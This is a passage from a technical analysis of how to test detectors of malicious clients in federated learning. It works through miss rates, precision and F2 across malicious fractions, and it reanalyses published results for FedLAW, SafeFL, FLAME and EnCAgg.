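$$\mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

If a detector catches all 20 attackers in a test, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 14%. If it misses one of the 20, that limit rises to 22%. To show at the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the detector must catch 59 attackers without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, it must catch 299.

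The table applies this to the test with 198 honest clients. Five runs, a common number in published work, are more than enough when 40% of clients are malicious but far too few when 1% are.

| Malicious fraction | Attackers per run | Attackers in five runs | Upper limit on the miss rate after five runs without a miss | Runs needed for 59 attackers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 26% | 30 |
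| 5% | 10 | 50 | 5.8% | 6 |
| 10% | 22 | 110 | 2.7% | 3 |
| 20% | 50 | 250 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 40% | 132 | 660 | 0.5% | 1 |

Each run needs a new random seed that changes the data split, the choice of attackers and the starting model. For a given seed, the honest clients should be the same at every malicious fraction, so that differences between fractions don't come from having different honest clients.

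Testing the same attackers in more rounds is no substitute for testing more attackers. If 20 attackers each take part in 50 rounds, the test yields 1,000 decisions, but a detector that misses a client once will often miss it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between decisions about the same client, the 1,000 decisions provide only about as much information as 39 independent ones. Honest clients are plentiful, but a low false-alarm rate for one set of 198 hospitals may likewise not hold for another.

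### Choosing the measures

Accuracy can be misleading, as tests of FedLAW on real client updates show. FedLAW, a method by Parsa and colleagues, learns a weight for each client. In one test on handwritten digits, where the attackers used a mixture of two attacks, its recall fell from 87% to 71% as the malicious fraction fell from 40% to 10%, but its accuracy rose from 90% to 94%. With 10% of clients malicious, a detector that flagged nobody would have had 90% accuracy.

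Precision, as the first section showed, changes with the malicious fraction even when both error rates stay the same. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}$$

Here $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The table shows a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, whose accuracy is 95% in every row.

| Malicious fraction | Precision | F2 score | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
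|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 93% | 0.95 | 60% |
| 20% | 83% | 0.92 | 80% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.88 | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.48 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.09 | 99.9% |

To keep a precision of 83% when 1% of clients are malicious, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Precision measured with 20% malicious clients is therefore a poor guide to precision with 1%, but an operator who knows the detector's false-alarm and miss rates can calculate its precision for any malicious fraction.

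The F2 score in the table comes from a family of measures that combine precision $P$ and recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, call accuracy potentially misleading when few clients are malicious. They argue that recall matters more than precision, because leaving attackers in the average does more harm than removing some honest clients, and they set $\beta = 2$ to reflect this. Written in numbers of clients, their score is

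$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of attackers caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of honest clients flagged. One miss weighs as much as four false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable, but it is a choice about costs that the operator should make, and F2 does not even apply it consistently. In the first section's example, a detector caught 8 of 10 attackers and flagged 99 honest clients. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, its errors cost 107 units, while flagging nobody costs 40. F2 nevertheless ranks the detector first, at 0.27, because flagging nobody always scores zero.

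F2 also changes with the malicious fraction, as the table shows, and it is useless when there are no attackers because it is zero whether there is one false alarm or a hundred. F2 can help compare detectors at a single fraction. For a sweep across fractions, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate should be reported separately, with the underlying counts.

A test report should state when detection began, which was the main question for Al Mallah and colleagues. Their detector checks whether a client's errors on the server's validation data shrink from round to round. They trained with ten clients, so even one attacker would have made up 10%. In a test on handwritten digits with continuous attacks, the shared model was 72% accurate at round 58 if detection started immediately, 82% if it started after ten rounds, 78% if it started after forty, and 75% with no detection. Because starting immediately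 was worse than not defending, a report should give separate error rates for early rounds, which an average over a long training run would hide.

### FedLAW from 40% down to 10%

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, four attack types, two levels of unevenness in the clients' labels and five runs per setting. They count a client as flagged when its weight in the average is at most 0.0001. The table shows the results against the mixture of two attacks at the lower level of unevenness. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

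| Malicious fraction | Digits: miss rate | Digits: false-alarm rate | CIFAR-10: miss rate | CIFAR-10: false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 5.2% |

When there were fewer attackers, FedLAW missed a larger share of them on digits but a smaller share on CIFAR-10. Recall, the share of malicious clients it caught, was lower at 10% malicious than at 40% in five of the 16 combinations of attack, data set and label unevenness, higher in six and equal in five. Some of these differences could be due to chance. For example, on digits with more uneven labels, recall against the mixed attack fell from 81% to 70%, but it varied by about 13 percentage points between runs, so five runs are too few to establish a decline.

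Misses in the table rise too much and too steadily to be chance, but this doesn't show that rare attackers are harder to recognise. FedLAW needs a limit on how many clients may have a nonzero weight, and the experiments set this limit from the true number of attackers. This limit and a cap on each client's weight together forced FedLAW to flag at least as many clients as there were attackers and at most ten more. On digits, FedLAW flagged almost exactly the number of attackers.

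If the server flags as many clients as there are attackers, it misses a larger share of attackers when they are rarer, even if the scores are equally good. As the malicious share falls, more honest clients have high scores and the server flags fewer clients, so honest clients make up a larger share of those flagged. Suppose honest and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The miss rate is then 13% when 40% of clients are malicious, 16% at 30%, 20% at 20% and 27% at 10%, close to the measured values on digits. At 1%, the same calculation gives about 52%.

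On CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious, FedLAW used its spare flags, flagging about 29 clients and catching nearly all of the 20 attackers. Ten extra flags equal half the number of attackers at 10%, but only an eighth at 40%. So the rule that sets the number of flags could account for much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 too.

FedLAW's results against a backdoor show that precision can fall even when a detector gets no worse. On digits with the less uneven labels, it caught every attacker at both ends of the sweep, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% at 40% malicious and 1.2% at 10%. Precision still fell from 98% to 90%, because attackers made up a smaller share of the clients.

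An operator does not know the true number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues suggest using an upper bound if one is available, or otherwise letting every client have a weight at first and gradually reducing how many can have one during training. Testing FedLAW with that procedure across a range of malicious fractions, including zero, would give a much better estimate of its errors in practice.

### SafeFL and the detectors it was compared with

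Dou and colleagues ran a wider comparison of nine detectors at malicious fractions of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They used 100 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data, had every client take part in every round, and averaged the results over all rounds. For most of the sweep they report only accuracy. The table shows six of the detectors under the Trim attack, an untargeted attack in which malicious clients send updates designed to move the combined model as far as possible from where it would otherwise go.

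| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | 57% | 62% | 73% | 78% | 81% |
| FLDetector | 65% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSight | 100% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 76% |
| SafeFL, median rule | 94% | 94% | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| SafeFL, clustering rule | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The 0% column is the most informative because accuracy there is one minus the false-alarm rate. FLDetector flagged 35% of honest clients when nobody attacked. A sweep that began at 10% malicious clients would have missed this, its worst failure, because at 10% it made four errors per 100 clients, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 4%.

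FLAME's accuracy rises steadily with the number of attackers. It keeps one group of just over half the clients and discards the rest, so each additional attacker can replace an honest client in the discarded group. When 10% of clients were malicious, it made 38 errors per 100 clients. Even if it caught all ten attackers, it also flagged 38 honest clients, for a precision of 21%.

Accuracy reveals much less about misses at low fractions. If $M$ is the miss rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate,

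$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \rho M - (1-\rho)F$$

so $M$ can be as high as one minus the accuracy, divided by $\rho$. An accuracy of 99% at 10% malicious, as SafeFL's clustering rule achieved, is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from zero to 10%. At 1% malicious, the same accuracy would be compatible with missing every attacker. These results therefore cannot show whether SafeFL misses a larger share of attackers when there are fewer of them.

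The formula also shows that the accuracies Dou and colleagues report at 30% malicious clients match their error rates only if the columns for false positives and false negatives are swapped. For FLDetector under a combined attack on the STL-10 image dataset, they list an accuracy of 70%, a false-positive rate of 100% and a false-negative rate of zero. With those error rates, the detector would flag all 100 clients in every 100, including the 70 honest ones, and its accuracy would be 30%. It would reach 70% if it flagged nobody and missed all 30 attackers. Dou and colleagues interpret the columns as printed, so they describe several detectors as flagging many honest clients when the larger problem was missed attackers.

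The second problem is that SafeFL's reported 94% accuracy conflicts with its median rule as described, which rejects about half the clients in every round. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, at least 40 of the rejected clients must be honest, so accuracy cannot exceed 60% unless many clients have exactly the same loss. The 94% presumably comes from a different rule or a different way of counting errors, and an operator should not rely on it until that is clear.

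### EnCAgg and the limits of measuring the shared model

The main tests of EnCAgg by Zhang, Yang and colleagues use 10% and 60% malicious clients. They measure the shared model's performance, not which clients the server removes. At 60%, EnCAgg kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 81% against an attack that makes small changes to honest-looking updates, while the seven other methods fell to about 20% or lower. This is strong evidence that EnCAgg does not need an honest majority, but it does not show whether EnCAgg finds a few attackers among many honest clients.

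On handwritten digits, the same attack with 10% malicious clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging, which filters out no attackers, from 99.4% to 97.4%. EnCAgg reached 98.2%. Since even plain averaging lost only 2 percentage points, a detector could miss most attackers and still look good. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging fell to 37%, so the shared model's accuracy is a much better sign of successful filtering there, although it still doesn't give a miss rate.

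The sweep on the news recommender tested malicious shares as low as 5%, or two or three of 50 clients. One measure was how often the model ranked an article the user clicked above one the user ignored. It did so 65.3% of the time with 5% of clients malicious, 65.2% with no attack and 62.3% with 80% malicious.

The stated fractions are also upper limits, because each attacker decides in every round whether to attack or behave honestly. If the two attackers among 20 clients each attacked half the time, a quarter of the rounds would contain no attack. This is realistic, but the results combine rounds with zero, one and two active attackers. Separate error rates for each case would be more useful.

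### When fewer attackers also means a weaker attack

Suppose $m$ of $N$ clients are attackers, and each pushes the model in the same direction with strength $\lambda$. If the server weights all clients equally, the attackers move the average by $m\lambda/N$. If each attacker behaves the same at every fraction, cutting the malicious share from 40% to 1% makes the combined push forty times weaker. Better model accuracy at 1% may therefore be due entirely to the weaker push rather than to the detector.

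The tester could keep the total push constant by making each remaining attacker push forty times harder. That would change the detection problem, because the updates would be much longer and easier to spot, and a server that limits update length would shrink them. Keeping the strength per attacker constant isolates the effect of imbalance on detection, while keeping the total strength constant tests whether a few attackers could do the same harm as many without standing out. The tester should state which version they used and measure the harm, including the success rate of any backdoor, as well as the error rates.

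In some attacks, each attacker's behaviour can change with the number of attackers. The Trim attack calculates its updates from their effect on the combined model, so the best updates for 10 attackers may differ from the best for 40.

Attackers can also change how the detector treats honest clients. BackdoorIndicator flagged about 5 of 100 honest clients when there was no attack. When ten clients carried out the Trim attack, it made 27 errors, and at least 17 were false alarms, since only ten clients were attackers. Missed attackers may have damaged the shared model, which made honest updates look unusual in later rounds. Running the detector on stored honest updates from a clean model would test this. If the extra false alarms disappear, the damaged model caused them.

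### Telling the failures apart

A detector's error rates often have more than one possible cause. A high miss rate, for example, can come from a misplaced threshold, too few malicious training examples, or a clustering step that has split the honest clients. The tester can tell these causes apart by keeping every client's score and repeating a few steps of the test.

| Check | Misplaced threshold | Too few malicious training examples | False split of honest clients |
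|---|---|---|---|
| Run without attackers | False alarms depend on where the threshold is | False alarms depend on where the threshold is | Large false-alarm rate |
| Area under the ROC curve on fresh clients | High | Low, even if high on the training set | Can be high for the scores used in clustering |
| New threshold from separate labelled updates | Catches many more attackers at an acceptable false-alarm rate | Still misses many attackers | Helps if it replaces the clustering step |
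| More malicious and benign training examples at the same ratio | Little change | Area under the curve rises | No change if the detector needs no training |

The simplest check for a misplaced threshold is to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate. The detector in the earlier example has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, but it misses 90% of attackers and flags 0.05% of honest clients. If the tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 5% of honest clients, the miss rate falls to 36%, assuming that scores for honest and malicious clients follow bell curves of equal spread.

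A second detector, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, would still miss about 74% of attackers at that 5% false-alarm rate, so changing the threshold would not fix it. To check whether it had too few training examples, the tester can train it on 10, 20, 40 and 80 malicious examples while keeping the ratio to benign ones constant. If the area keeps rising, the detector needed more examples. If it stays near 0.76, the features probably do not separate the two classes, and more examples of the same kind will not help. A detector that does well on new simulated attackers but badly on real ones has a third problem, a training set that does not resemble the federation.

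The clearest sign of a false split is a high false-alarm rate without attackers that falls as attackers are added. FLAME fits this pattern. It flagged 43% of honest clients with no attack and 28% (after correcting the swapped columns) when 30% of clients were malicious. To confirm this, the tester can drop the clustering step and apply a threshold above the median to the same scores. If that catches the attackers with few false alarms, the scores were good and the clustering was at fault.

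An average error rate can hide how errors are distributed across rounds and clients. A miss rate of 50% may mean that the detector misses half the attackers in every round, or that it catches them all in half the rounds and discards the wrong group in the rest, missing every attacker. The tester should therefore report how often the detector misses every attacker in a round. The tester should also report false alarms by client, because an overall rate of 5% could mean that every honest client has a 5% chance of exclusion in each round, or that the server rejects the same tenth of honest clients half the time.
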